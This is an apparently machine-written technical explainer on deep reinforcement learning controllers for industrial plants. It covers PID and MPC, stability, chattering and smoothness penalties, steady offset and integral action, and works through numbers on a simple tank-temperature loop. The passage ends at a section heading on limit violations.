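# Deep reinforcement learning controllers in physical plants: oscillation, broken limits, faulty sensor readings and verification

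## How a plant is controlled and what a learned controller replaces

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in industrial equipment at chosen values. Most controllers compute their actions from a short formula, while others solve an optimisation problem over a mathematical model of the equipment. A deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) controller instead uses a neural network whose weights are set by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The trained network turns measurements into movements of valves, heaters or pumps.

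### The feedback loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a reactor, a vacuum chamber or a building's cooling system. The process variable is the quantity an operator wants to hold steady, such as the temperature of the liquid in a tank, and the setpoint is the value the operator wants it to have. The controller acts on the plant through an actuator, such as a valve or a heater. A sensor measures the process variable, the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and adjusts the actuator, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again.

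An engineer could fix a sequence of actions in advance and play it back whatever the plant does, which is open-loop control. A feedback controller chooses each action based on the plant's state, so the plant and controller must be analysed together as a closed loop. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write the plant as a function f that maps the current state s and action a to the next state, and the controller as a function π from state to action. A target s* is an equilibrium of the closed loop if f(s*, π(s*)) = s*, so a plant at the target stays there. The loop is stable if trajectories that start near s* remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Stability depends on both f and π, so a controller that is stable on one tank may be unstable on another.

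The definition leaves out sampling, dead time and saturation, which affect real loops. A digital controller reads the sensor at fixed intervals and holds the actuator still in between. Many plants also have dead time, a delay between a movement of the actuator and its first effect on the sensor, for example because heated liquid has to travel down a pipe to reach the thermometer. During this delay, the controller corrects the error without knowing what its last correction did. Every actuator also saturates, meaning that it reaches a limit it cannot move past, such as a valve being fully open. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, point out that the feedback loop is broken when the actuator is at its limit, and the plant runs in open loop until the demanded action comes back within range.

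### A loop small enough to compute by hand

One example loop will supply the worked numbers from here on. Let x be the deviation of a tank's temperature from its setpoint, in °C, sampled once a minute, so that the aim is x = 0. Let u be the heating action, again as a deviation from its resting level, which can range from −2 to +2. Let d be a load disturbance, such as a change in the temperature of the feed. Then

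x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5u(t) + d(t).

Without control, the tank's temperature deviation shrinks by a tenth every minute. Each unit of heating adds half a degree per minute. The loop has no dead time beyond the one-minute sampling interval.

Engineers usually learn how a plant responds by running a bump test, in which they let the plant settle, change the actuator by a fixed amount and record what happens. Here the heating steps from 0 to 1 at minute 0, with no disturbance.

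| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (°C) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 3.26 | 4.39 | 4.79 | 5 |

The row follows the formula x(t) = 5(1 − 0.9^t). Engineers describe such a curve by its gain and its time constant, which is the time the response takes to cover 63% of its final distance. Here the gain is 5 °C per unit of heating, and the time constant is about nine and a half minutes. For plants with a smooth, one-directional step response, Åström and Murray add the dead time and treat the three numbers as good enough for choosing a controller's settings.

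A constant disturbance of 0.6 would push the uncontrolled tank to 6 °C above its setpoint, and u = −1.2 cancels it exactly. A constant disturbance of 1.2 saturates the heater at its lower limit of u = −2, which cancels only 1.0 of the disturbance each minute. The remaining 0.2 leaves the tank 2 °C above its setpoint, and no controller can do better with that heater.

### PID control

The standard industrial controller is the PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. It works on the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, and adds up three terms:

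u = kp·e + ki·(accumulated sum of e) + kd·(rate of change of e).

The proportional term increases with the current error. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so engineers usually use it to correct a loop that settles off target. The derivative term extrapolates the error a short way ahead and damps the response, but it also amplifies sensor noise. An engineer tunes the loop by choosing the gains kp, ki and kd.

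If the example loop starts 4 °C too hot, with kp = 0.6 and the other gains at zero, the formula gives u = −2.4. The heater is limited to −2, so the next deviation is 3.6 − 1.0 = 2.6 °C. After that, u stays within the heater's range and the deviation is multiplied each minute by 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, giving 1.56, 0.94, 0.56 and so on towards zero.

Surveys show that most industrial controllers use this simple rule. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. In that survey, 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. In a later survey of over 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms, 3.7% used all three terms, and 1.9% used something more advanced.

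PID controllers have known defects, which engineers can fix or work around. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle saturates, but the speed error persists and the integral term keeps growing. When the car regains its speed, the controller is still commanding more than full throttle, and the car overshoots badly. Feeding the difference between the commanded and actual throttle back into the integral removes this problem, which is called integrator windup. The PID formula also has no term for a limit on temperature or pressure, which is harder to fix. Engineers tune the loop conservatively to keep the plant within its limits, and separate interlocks shut the equipment down if that fails.

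### Model predictive control and what its theory guarantees

Model predictive control (MPC) includes limits explicitly in its calculation. At every sample, the controller uses a model of the plant to search for the sequence of actions over the next N steps with the lowest total penalty for deviation from the target and actuator effort. It considers only sequences that keep every predicted state and action within its constraints. The controller applies the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest, and solves the problem again at the next sample.

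In the example loop, planning ahead can prevent a limit violation. Suppose the temperature must stay below x = 5, the tank is at its setpoint, and the schedule says that hot feed will arrive for two minutes, adding d = 3.5 in each. The proportional controller from above does nothing in the first minute because the error is still zero. The temperature rises to 3.5, the heater drops to its limit of −2, and the next reading is 3.15 − 1.0 + 3.5 = 5.65, which is above the temperature limit. An MPC controller with the schedule in its model calculates that any first action of −1.45 or lower, followed by −2, keeps the peak below 5, so it turns the heater down before the temperature reading changes. This advantage comes entirely from the forecast, so it disappears if the schedule is wrong or missing.

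A learned controller mainly gives up the guarantees that engineers can prove for MPC. *Once upon a time step* (2023) lists constraint satisfaction, recursive feasibility and closed-loop stability as the properties a robust design should have. Recursive feasibility means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will still have one at the next step. Without it, a controller could obey its constraints and still reach a state where no action satisfies them.

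*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the standard argument, which requires the plan to end in a small terminal set around the target, where a known simple control law keeps the plant for good. One minute later, deleting the action just used from the previous plan, shifting the others forward and appending one action of the simple law gives a new plan that satisfies every constraint, so a solution exists. With a suitable terminal cost, this shifted plan's cost is no higher than the previous optimum minus the cost of the step just taken, and the new optimum is no higher than that. The optimal cost therefore falls at every step until the plant reaches its target, which makes it a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure whose steady decrease proves stability.

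The argument assumes an exact model and fixed constraints. Disturbances, errors in estimating the state, changing limits and a solver that runs out of time all need further analysis. The terminal set and terminal cost are also hard to design, and simplified versions tend to be overcautious. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer can do without them by extending the horizon and multiplying the cost of the extra stretch by a weight λ. If λ is large enough, the designer can certify a region of starting states from which the problem stays feasible and the plant converges to its target. This region expands as λ increases. The result still depends on the model and on a condition about how the optimal cost decreases near the target. But a plant engineer would like this kind of guarantee for any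 controller, with a proof that covers everything that follows from a given set of starting states.

Models also cost money to maintain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020) note that a model-based controller performs worse as the plant drifts, and that identifying a new model can take two weeks or more of experiments on the running process. This upkeep is their main reason for wanting a controller that learns from interaction and needs no explicit model.

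### Deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the agent and the plant is its environment. At each step the agent receives the state s, chooses an action a, and gets a reward r. For the example loop, the state could be the temperature deviation x, the action the heating u, and the reward −(x² + u²), which is highest when the tank is at its setpoint and u is zero. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The policy is the function from states to actions, and it is trained to maximize the expected return. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network.

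The state has to contain everything that affects the plant's future, and a single thermometer reading often does not. With dead time, for instance, the effects of recent actions have not yet reached the sensor. Ma and colleagues had this problem when they trained a policy for a polymerisation reactor, and solved it by adding past data to the network's input, according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*.

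The algorithms that dominate this field train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose the critic rates an action at −20, and the plant then returns a reward of −5 and lands in a state where the critic rates the actor's next action at −12. With γ = 0.99 the better-informed estimate is −5 + 0.99 × (−12) = −16.88, so training nudges the critic's figure up towards it, and nudges the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. Three versions recur in work on process control:

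- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from data gathered with the current policy and restrains how far any one update can change that policy.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor that outputs one definite action per state, and reuses stored experience from earlier policies.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses stored experience, but adds a bonus for randomness in the actions so that the policy keeps exploring.

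All of them need a great deal of data. Vernade and colleagues train SAC on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot commonly used as a benchmark, and the robot needs about 200,000 steps to learn to run well. At one step per minute, the example loop would take 139 days to produce that many, and for much of that time a half-trained controller would be trying out bad actions. Developers therefore usually train in a simulator and accept that it will differ somewhat from the plant. After training they commonly freeze the weights, so the controller installed in the plant is a fixed function. It takes little compute to evaluate and has no optimisation to solve at each sample, but it contains no model or constraints that an engineer could inspect.

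### Where the network goes

"A deep RL controller" can mean different arrangements. In the most radical one, the network replaces the PID controller. It takes in the measurements and moves the actuator directly, so u = π(x) in the example loop, and every property of the closed loop depends on the network. Spielberg and colleagues build this kind of controller with an algorithm derived from DDPG.

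A more cautious design leaves the PID loops in place and lets the policy choose their setpoints. In the example loop, the policy would output a desired temperature and the proportional controller would control the heating. This layering is much older than deep RL, and Åström and Murray describe it as the normal structure of advanced control, with PID controllers in the lower layer connected directly to sensors and actuators. Bloor and colleagues survey uses in which the policy pursues economic aims, such as following electricity prices, and one design in which the lower layer is an MPC controller that enforces the constraints.

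The lower layer offers protection only if it suits the plant. Vernade and colleagues found this when they halved the friction in their robot's joints after training. A policy that commanded the joint motors directly lost most of its performance, and one that commanded joint angles through a fixed low-level controller did only slightly better. Performance recovered when the low-level controller adjusted its gains to the new friction, but that version relied on shortcuts, so the usual proofs of adaptive control no longer hold for it.

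The policy can also adjust the PID gains instead of controlling the plant directly. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats controller tuning and direct control as the main divisions of the literature. McClement and colleagues, cited in Bloor's survey, trained a tuner on a wide range of simulated processes so that it could quickly tune a controller for a process it had not been trained on. Tuning is attractive because a designer can limit in advance the harm the policy can do. In the example loop with only a proportional term, any kp between 0 and 3 shrinks the deviation by at least a tenth each minute when there is no disturbance, even if the network picks a new gain every minute and the heater saturates. A network confined to that range therefore cannot destabilise this loop. Dead time or an integral term would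 make the safe range harder to find, but the same approach would still apply.

Researchers mostly compare these designs on simulated plants, two of which come up very often. One is the continuous stirred-tank reactor, a single vessel where reactants flow in, mix and react while product flows out and a coolant carries away heat. If the reaction gives off heat, it can run away, because a hotter mixture reacts faster and so heats itself further.

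The Tennessee Eastman process, published in 1993 by Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company, simulates a whole chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. It has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, and it is unstable without control.

### Why the best return need not mean a stable loop

Vernade and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "almost synonymous with seeking optimality", whereas control engineers have historically put stability first. This might seem to be only a difference in preference, because if the reward penalises deviation from the setpoint, a policy with the highest possible return would seem to bring the plant there.

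An optimal policy does guarantee stability in one important case, the linear quadratic regulator, which has a linear plant, an undiscounted quadratic cost and no actuator limits. For the example loop with cost x² + u² and no disturbance, the optimal policy is u = −0.624x, and the total future cost from a deviation x is 2.12x². Each minute, this future cost falls by exactly the cost incurred in that minute, so it is a Lyapunov function, and the proof of optimality also proves stability. The deviation shrinks to 0.59 times its previous value each minute.

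Many control designs that are optimal on paper lack robust stability. Vernade and colleagues cite the most famous demonstration, a 1978 paper by John Doyle. Doyle showed that regulators designed to be optimal for a linear plant with noisy measurements have no guaranteed margin for error in the plant model.

Discounting can also break the link, even with a perfect model. If the 0.9 in the example loop is changed to 1.2, the tank behaves like a runaway reactor, and its deviation grows by a fifth each minute if left alone. Suppose the cost is x² + 10u², which penalises heating heavily, with γ = 0.5 and no limits on the heater. The optimal policy is u = −0.094x, with a total discounted cost of 3.25 from a start of 1 °C. Under this policy the deviation grows by 15% a minute and passes 17 °C within twenty minutes. Any proportional policy that brings the temperature back has a discounted cost above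 5.2, so a perfect learner would not select it.

Nobody would train with such a short horizon. With the more usual γ = 0.99, a proportional policy has a finite cost only if it holds the growth below about 0.5% a minute, which is close to requiring stability. If the reward is well chosen and the discount factor is near 1, discounting is probably a smaller problem than deep RL's failure to find the optimum. Vernade and colleagues describe the standard actor-critic algorithms as largely heuristic: the updates follow biased gradients, in some known cases they diverge or settle on inferior policies, and SAC has no guarantee of convergence with neural networks. The regulator's proof applies only to the exact optimal cost, so it does not cover a network that comes within a few percent of that cost on the states visited in training.

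Standard RL does not guarantee that a controller respects the plant's limits either. It maximizes the average of summed rewards, and a limit counts toward that objective only if the designer adds a penalty to the reward. The policy can then accept a rare violation in exchange for a small daily saving, and it may break the limit freely while it is still learning. Bloor and colleagues also list closed-loop stability and settling exactly on the setpoint among the aims that standard RL formulations do not address, and they argue for combining RL with established control methods to achieve them.

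## Oscillation and steady offset

A controller can stay within every limit and still fail to hold its setpoint, either because the plant keeps oscillating around it or because the plant settles at a small, steady offset. Both problems occur with badly tuned PID loops and with trained networks. The two kinds of controller share some causes, but a few come from the network's training. The usual remedies for one problem tend to worsen the other.

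### Chattering and cycling

The word "oscillation" covers two faults. In one, called chattering, the actuator reverses at nearly every sample while the process variable hardly moves, because the plant smooths out fast changes. In the bump test on the example loop, one steady unit of heating moved the temperature by 5 °C. A heater that alternates between +1 and −1 every minute moves it only 0.26 °C either way. Chattering wears valves, heats motors and wastes energy.

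In a sustained cycle, the process variable itself swings, usually more slowly, with a period that depends on the plant's delay and inertia. The swing affects the product and can push the plant to a limit.

### How steep a policy can be

Both faults depend on the policy's slope, the change in action per unit change in the measurement. The proportional policy u = −kx has a slope of size k everywhere. A network's slope varies from state to state, so researchers bound it with a Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which |π(x₁) − π(x₂)| ≤ K|x₁ − x₂| holds for every pair of states. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes this global constant from a local one, which applies only within a neighbourhood. Kwak and Hwang point out that a single global bound can rule out the best policy because no one constant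 suits every region.

With u = −kx and no disturbance, the example loop becomes x(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5k)x(t). The deviation shrinks if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be between −0.2 and 3.8. Above k = 1.8 the factor is negative and the temperature overshoots every minute. At k = 3, a starting deviation of 1 °C is followed by −0.6, 0.36, −0.22 and so on, an oscillation that dies out. Above k = 3.8 the deviation grows until the heater saturates. The heater then switches between its two limits every minute, and the deviation alternates between +0.53 and −0.53 °C indefinitely.

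Now suppose each reading reaches the controller one minute late, so that u(t) = −kx(t−1). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.5k·x(t−1).

Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − 0.9z + 0.5k = 0. For k above about 0.4 the roots are complex with magnitude √(0.5k), so the temperature oscillates, and the oscillation dies out only if k is below 2. One sample of delay therefore removes nearly half of the stable range. With k = 3 and a start of 1 °C, the readings are now 1, −0.10, −1.09, −0.83, 0.25, 1.23, 0.73, −0.35 and −1.31. Saturation stops the growth, and the temperature keeps cycling at about ±1.3 °C with a period of about six samples. The same policy settles in a few minutes in a simulator that leaves out the delay, so this cycling would not appear there.

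The reward affects how steep the policy is. If it is −x², with no penalty for using the heater, the best policy has k = 1.8, which brings the tank to its setpoint in one minute whenever the heater's range allows. With the reward −(x² + u²), the best k was 0.62. Both policies work well without delay. With the one-minute delay, the oscillation still shrinks by 44% each minute under the gentler policy, but by only 5% under the steeper one. A heater 12% stronger than the simulated one then makes the steeper policy cycle indefinitely. So a reward that ignores the actuator need not cause a cycle by itself, but it leads to a policy that tolerates very little error in the model.

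Sensor noise is a more common cause of chattering. Suppose each reading carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. At k = 0.6 the heater's action then has a standard deviation of 0.06, and at k = 3 it has one of 0.64. Five times the slope produces ten times the heater movement, because at k = 3 the heater's reactions to noise also disturb the tank. (The same slope determines how far a single wrong reading moves the actuator, a separate problem treated under faulty sensors.)

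For a policy with many inputs, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the rate of change of the action in the same way. If J is the matrix of the policy's slopes, s the true state and ε the sensor noise, then

da/dt = J·(ds/dt) + J·(dε/dt).

The first term depends only on the policy's slope along the direction in which the plant moves. The noise can point in any direction, so the second term stays small only if the slope is gentle in all of them. Researchers call a gentle slope along the plant's motion temporal smoothness and a gentle slope in all directions spatial smoothness. Most methods against chattering aim at one or both.

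### Why trained policies chatter

Training can also produce a steep policy when the reward does not call for one. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) used a very simple plant in which the next position is the present position plus the action, with no noise or delay. The ideal action equals the distance to the goal, so the ideal slope is exactly 1. The trained agents instead learned something close to an on-off switch, and their actions oscillated around the goal. The researchers suspect that oscillation learned early in training is a local optimum that the agent fails to leave.

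They also observed that networks were more prone to chattering when they could act much faster than the plant responded. Thermal plants respond slowly, so a designer who samples every second because the hardware permits it may make chattering more likely. They found, too, that algorithms that randomise their actions during training, such as PPO and SAC, tended to learn smoother policies than DDPG and its refinement TD3.

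Mysore and colleagues tested the remedy a control engineer would try first, filtering the network's output, on their simple plant. They used filters tuned for a PID controller. A median filter and a moving average caused mild overshoot and oscillation, and a finite impulse response filter caused a complete loss of control. A filter adds lag, so the plant's dynamics no longer match those in the simulator where the policy was trained. The network can be trained with the filter in place, but it then needs past states among its inputs. Mysore and colleagues made this work on simple tasks but failed on a drone.

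### Penalising changes in action

Their own remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), alters the training objective. If J(π) is the usual objective for the actor, CAPS maximises

J(π) − λ_T·‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S·‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖,

where s̄ is a random state drawn from a normal distribution around s_t. The first penalty discourages different actions at consecutive states, and the second discourages different actions at neighbouring ones. The weights λ_T and λ_S set their strength. For u = −kx the two penalties equal k times the temperature change over one step and k times the size of the random shift, so both push the slope down.

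To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues decompose the action signal into frequencies and compute

Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) · Σ M_i·f_i,

where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i, n the number of frequencies and f_s the sampling rate. A lower score means smoother action. Across four simulated benchmarks and four algorithms, with 11 agents trained for each combination, CAPS lowered the average score every time. The cost in reward was uneven. On a pendulum task with DDPG, the score fell from 47.6 to 7.1 (in thousandths) while the average reward dropped from −146 to −188, because the agents reached their goal more slowly.

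In the drone flights, the controllers had to follow a pilot's commands for rotation speed. They included a tuned PID controller and Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to make it smooth with an elaborate reward.

| Controller in real flight | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Motor current (A) | Smoothness score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
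| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO with both (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by almost 80% compared with Neuroflight, and all ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, compared with only a few Neuroflight agents. But its tracking error was almost 80% larger than Neuroflight's, and the gap with PID was larger still. A drone pilot can tolerate that, but in a plant whose product depends on temperature, such an increase in error might cost more than the worn valve.

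### Later penalties

A designer can also put the penalty into the reward, which leaves the learning algorithm untouched. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare three versions, which subtract from each reward λ times the square of

- the first difference, a_t − a_{t−1};
- the second difference, a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2};
- the third difference, a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}, which they call jerk.

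Ahmed and colleagues trained PPO with a third-difference penalty on four benchmarks, using five random seeds for each. They added the last three actions to the state so that the reward still depended only on what the policy could observe. The penalty reduced the standard deviation of the jerk by 79% on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and by 39% to 77% on the other three benchmarks. The average reward fell from 1,052 to 725 on Half-Cheetah and from 1,977 to 1,379 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but rose slightly on the other two.

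They conclude that the third difference gives the best trade-off, but their comparison is biased towards it. They measured smoothness by jerk, which is the quantity this version penalises. They also used λ = 0.1 throughout, although the strength of the penalty at a given λ depends on the order of the difference. For an action that alternates between +1 and −1, the three squared differences are 4, 16 and 64, so the third version penalises chattering sixteen times as heavily as the first. A stronger first-difference penalty might have done as well. Higher orders do have one advantage for a process plant. They do not penalise a steady ramp, so a valve can still travel a long way if it moves evenly.

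Ahmed and colleagues also report 60% fewer equipment switching events in a simulated two-zone heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system, which they identified from building data. This is the result closest to process control in the work on smoothing, but they do not give the underlying counts, and they infer the energy savings from other studies of frequent switching.

Kwak and Hwang object that CAPS draws random neighbours from a normal distribution around the present state. Some of these are states that the plant would never visit, and forcing similar actions there can reduce performance for no benefit. Their method, ASAP, defines neighbours as the states that could have followed from the same preceding state. A second output of the network, π_P, learns to predict from s_{t−1} the action that the policy will take at s_t. The loss includes ‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_{t−1})‖², which pulls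 the actual action towards the average action over the states that could have followed s_{t−1}. The loss also penalises second differences of the actions.

On six benchmarks, this lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC. With PPO on Hopper, the return fell by 7%, compared with 19% for CAPS. In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a cube, the average return barely changed, but its spread across runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang attribute this to some runs exploring too little to learn the task properly.

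Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, drops the spatial penalty and keeps only the temporal penalty ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖². It raises the penalty's weight linearly from zero to λ during training, so that the policy first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. They prove that the temporal penalty also has a spatial effect. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action taken there, and so towards each other. The expected squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. Nearby states therefore receive similar actions only to the extent that they can lead to the same next states, which depends on the randomness in the plant and in the training.

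Over five benchmarks and two algorithms, CATS reduced the smoothness score by 63.2% on average. On the three walking robots, it was the only one of six methods that never lowered the mean return, and it added the least training time, 19.8%. Increasing the penalty gradually seems to account for much of this. On Ant, a four-legged robot, SAC reached a return of 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with a gradually increasing penalty. CATS policies also remained smoother and had higher returns than unpenalised ones at every level of measurement noise tested.

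Nearly all this evidence comes from robots, which respond in fractions of a second and have little dead time. It shows convincingly that a designer can remove chattering with moderate drawbacks. It is much weaker evidence about slow cycles in plants with long delays.

### Smooth policies and unstable loops

Smoothness is a property of the policy or its actions, while stability is a property of the closed loop. A smooth policy guarantees stability only in the special case where the plant is stable on its own and the policy is flat enough. The example tank is such a plant. If π(0) = 0 and the policy's Lipschitz constant K is below 0.2, then |x(t+1)| ≤ (0.9 + 0.5K)|x(t)|, so the deviation shrinks toward zero. It still does if the readings arrive late. The guarantee covers only weak controllers, though, which can at best halve the effect of a constant disturbance.

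If the plant is unstable, smoothness can conflict with stability. In the earlier runaway version of the loop, with 1.2 in place of 0.9, the policy u = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, zero for both CAPS penalties and a perfect smoothness score, yet the tank runs away. Stabilising this loop takes a slope of at least 0.4, so any smoothness bound below that would exclude every policy that works.

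The smoothness score can also miss a real oscillation because it weights each amplitude by its frequency. With one sample a minute, a heater swing with a one-hour period scores one-thirtieth as much as a swing of the same size that reverses every minute. A plant operator would probably find the hourly swing more troublesome.

Ahn and colleagues found that smooth control did not guarantee success when they moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. The arm had to bring its tip to a target and stay within 5 cm of it for one second. In simulation, policies trained with CAPS did this 99.9% of the time. On the real arm, the CAPS policy had the lowest smoothness score of the three tested (lower is smoother) but succeeded on none of the 36 targets. CATS succeeded on 16.7% and plain PPO on 2.8%. With the tolerance widened to 10 cm, CAPS succeeded on half of the targets, which looks more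 like settling in the wrong place than oscillation. Proving stability requires analysing the plant and policy together, for example with a Lyapunov proof.

### Why a policy without memory settles off target

In the example loop, a constant disturbance d leaves the policy u = −kx at rest where x = 0.9x − 0.5kx + d, which gives

x = d / (0.1 + 0.5k).

With k = 1.5 and d = 0.2, the tank settles 0.235 °C above its setpoint. To cancel the disturbance, the controller has to hold the heater at a lower level, and it does so only while there is an error. A steeper policy needs a smaller error to produce the same action, but steepness causes oscillation.

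| Slope k | Factor per minute, no delay | Size of oscillation per minute, one sample of delay | Offset for d = 0.2, no delay (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | × 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | × 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 1.8 | 0 | × 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | −0.60 | grows until saturation | 0.13 |

An offset of 0.05 °C would need k = 7.8, far outside the stable range even without delay. The table also shows that if a smoothing penalty flattens the slope from 1.5 to 0.6, it doubles the offset as a side effect.

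A nonlinear network has the same difficulty. The plant rests at x = 0 only if the policy outputs exactly −2d there. A policy that depends only on x has a single output at x = 0, so it can cancel only one value of the disturbance d. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) adds that some error usually remains because the network only approximates the best policy and training stops after a finite time.

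Sometimes a controller earns more reward by leaving an offset. For example, if the reward is −(x² + u²) and the disturbance d is 0.2, holding the tank at its setpoint requires u = −0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.160 per minute. Letting it rest at x = 0.077 reduces the penalty to 0.154, so a perfect learner that knew the disturbance would leave that offset. Designers of model predictive controllers often avoid this by penalising changes in u instead of its level, so that a steady action incurs no penalty.

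Spielberg and colleagues trained a controller for the air temperature of a simulated HVAC system, using the negative absolute error as the reward. An offset remained after each setpoint change, even with longer training episodes. They then changed the reward to 0 whenever the error had shrunk since the last sample and −1 otherwise, which made the offset small and the response less noisy. The new reward penalizes a lasting error by the full −1 at every sample, however small the error is, whereas the old one barely penalized an error of a tenth of a degree. But the new reward does not give the controller a mechanism that forces the error to zero.

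The lack of such a mechanism matters most when the plant changes. In another simulation, Spielberg and colleagues trained a controller for paper moisture until its error was below 0.0001, then switched off learning. When they doubled the plant's gain, the moisture drifted away from its setpoint. The controller recovered only because they let it resume training, which took about 400 seconds. A policy with frozen weights could not have recovered this way.

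### Integral action

The standard way to remove a steady offset is the integral term of a PID controller. Let S be the running sum of all deviations so far, and let the example loop use u = −1.5x − 0.3S. When d = 0.2 arrives, the deviation is 0.20 °C after two minutes, 0.11 after five and 0.04 after ten, and it continues towards zero. S stops changing only when x = 0, so if the loop settles without saturating the heater, it settles at the setpoint. This holds for any constant d and would still hold if the heater's gain changed.

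A network that receives its own previous action as an input could in principle learn integral action, since u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.3x(t) is a form of it. But the coefficient on u(t−1) has to be exactly 1, and nothing in training ensures that. If the network learns 0.95 instead, the contribution of each past action shrinks by 5% at every step. In the steady state the policy then behaves like u = −6x, and d = 0.2 leaves an offset of 0.065 °C.

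Weber and colleagues build the exact sum into the controller and let the network decide what goes into it. In their method, integral action state augmentation, the actor has two outputs for each actuator. One acts directly and the other feeds an accumulator:

u_k = u_{P,k} + T_I·(u_{I,0} + u_{I,1} + … + u_{I,k}).

T_I is a fixed weight. The accumulator has protection against windup, like that in a PID controller. The network also receives its two previous outputs as inputs. An extra penalty discourages large values of either output early in training and later fades to zero. The method works with any actor-critic algorithm and needs no plant model.

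Weber and colleagues tested it with DDPG in two simulations, training 550 agents with and 550 without the accumulator for each. One task was to hold the voltage of a small power grid while its load varied, and the other was to make the currents in an electric motor follow a changing reference. They scored each controller by the average square root of the normalised error, which gives small errors extra weight. The steady-state scores of the best agents were:

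| Steady-state error score | Plain DDPG | DDPG with accumulator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Electric motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The error score fell by 48% on the grid and by 62% on the motor. The paper gives these reductions as 52% and 38%, which match the share of the error that remained. On the grid, the learned controller matched a PI controller in steady state and reacted faster to load changes. On the motor, the PI controller was far more accurate. Weber and colleagues had tuned the learning settings only for the grid, which may explain part of the gap.

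Another, more basic reason is probably that the accumulator sums a learned output, u_I, whereas in a PI controller it sums the error itself. The loop settles where u_I is zero, so if the network outputs zero slightly to one side of the setpoint, the plant settles there too. Training can move this point closer to the setpoint without ever placing it exactly there, and a mismatch between simulator and plant could shift it again. With the accumulator, results also varied more between training runs, and on the motor the median agent did slightly worse than the median agent without it. Both tests were simulations, and Weber and colleagues leave hardware trials to future work.

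PID-structured policies avoid the misplaced zero because they integrate the true error. The gain-tuning policies described earlier have this structure, strictly if training fixes the three gains and more loosely if a network keeps adjusting them. Weber and colleagues cite another loose form, in which Lu and colleagues add a network's output to that of an ordinary PID controller on a motor. The integral term cancels a constant bias in the network's output as it would any other constant disturbance.

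A policy with three fixed gains cannot respond gently in one operating region and sharply in another. Designers often want a network because it can do this. The looser policy forms recover some of this flexibility, but they make stability a concern again.

The integral gain also has a stability limit, which delay lowers sharply. With the proportional gain at 1.5, the example loop without delay is stable for any positive integral gain up to 4.6. One sample of delay lowers that limit to about 0.42. If a learner chose an integral gain of 0.5 in a simulator without delay, its policy would remove the offset quickly in the simulator but make the delayed tank oscillate.

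## Why learned controllers break temperature and pressure limits

A small oscillation or steady offset does little harm in the middle of a plant's operating range, but near a temperature or pressure limit either can push the plant past it. Plants often run near their limits on purpose, since many reactions go faster when hot and cooling uses energy. A controller trained to maximize profit or throughput therefore learns to run there too. Designers can add a penalty to the reward for crossing a limit, but the policy with the highest return will still cross it whenever the gain is larger than the penalty.

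### What a penalty does

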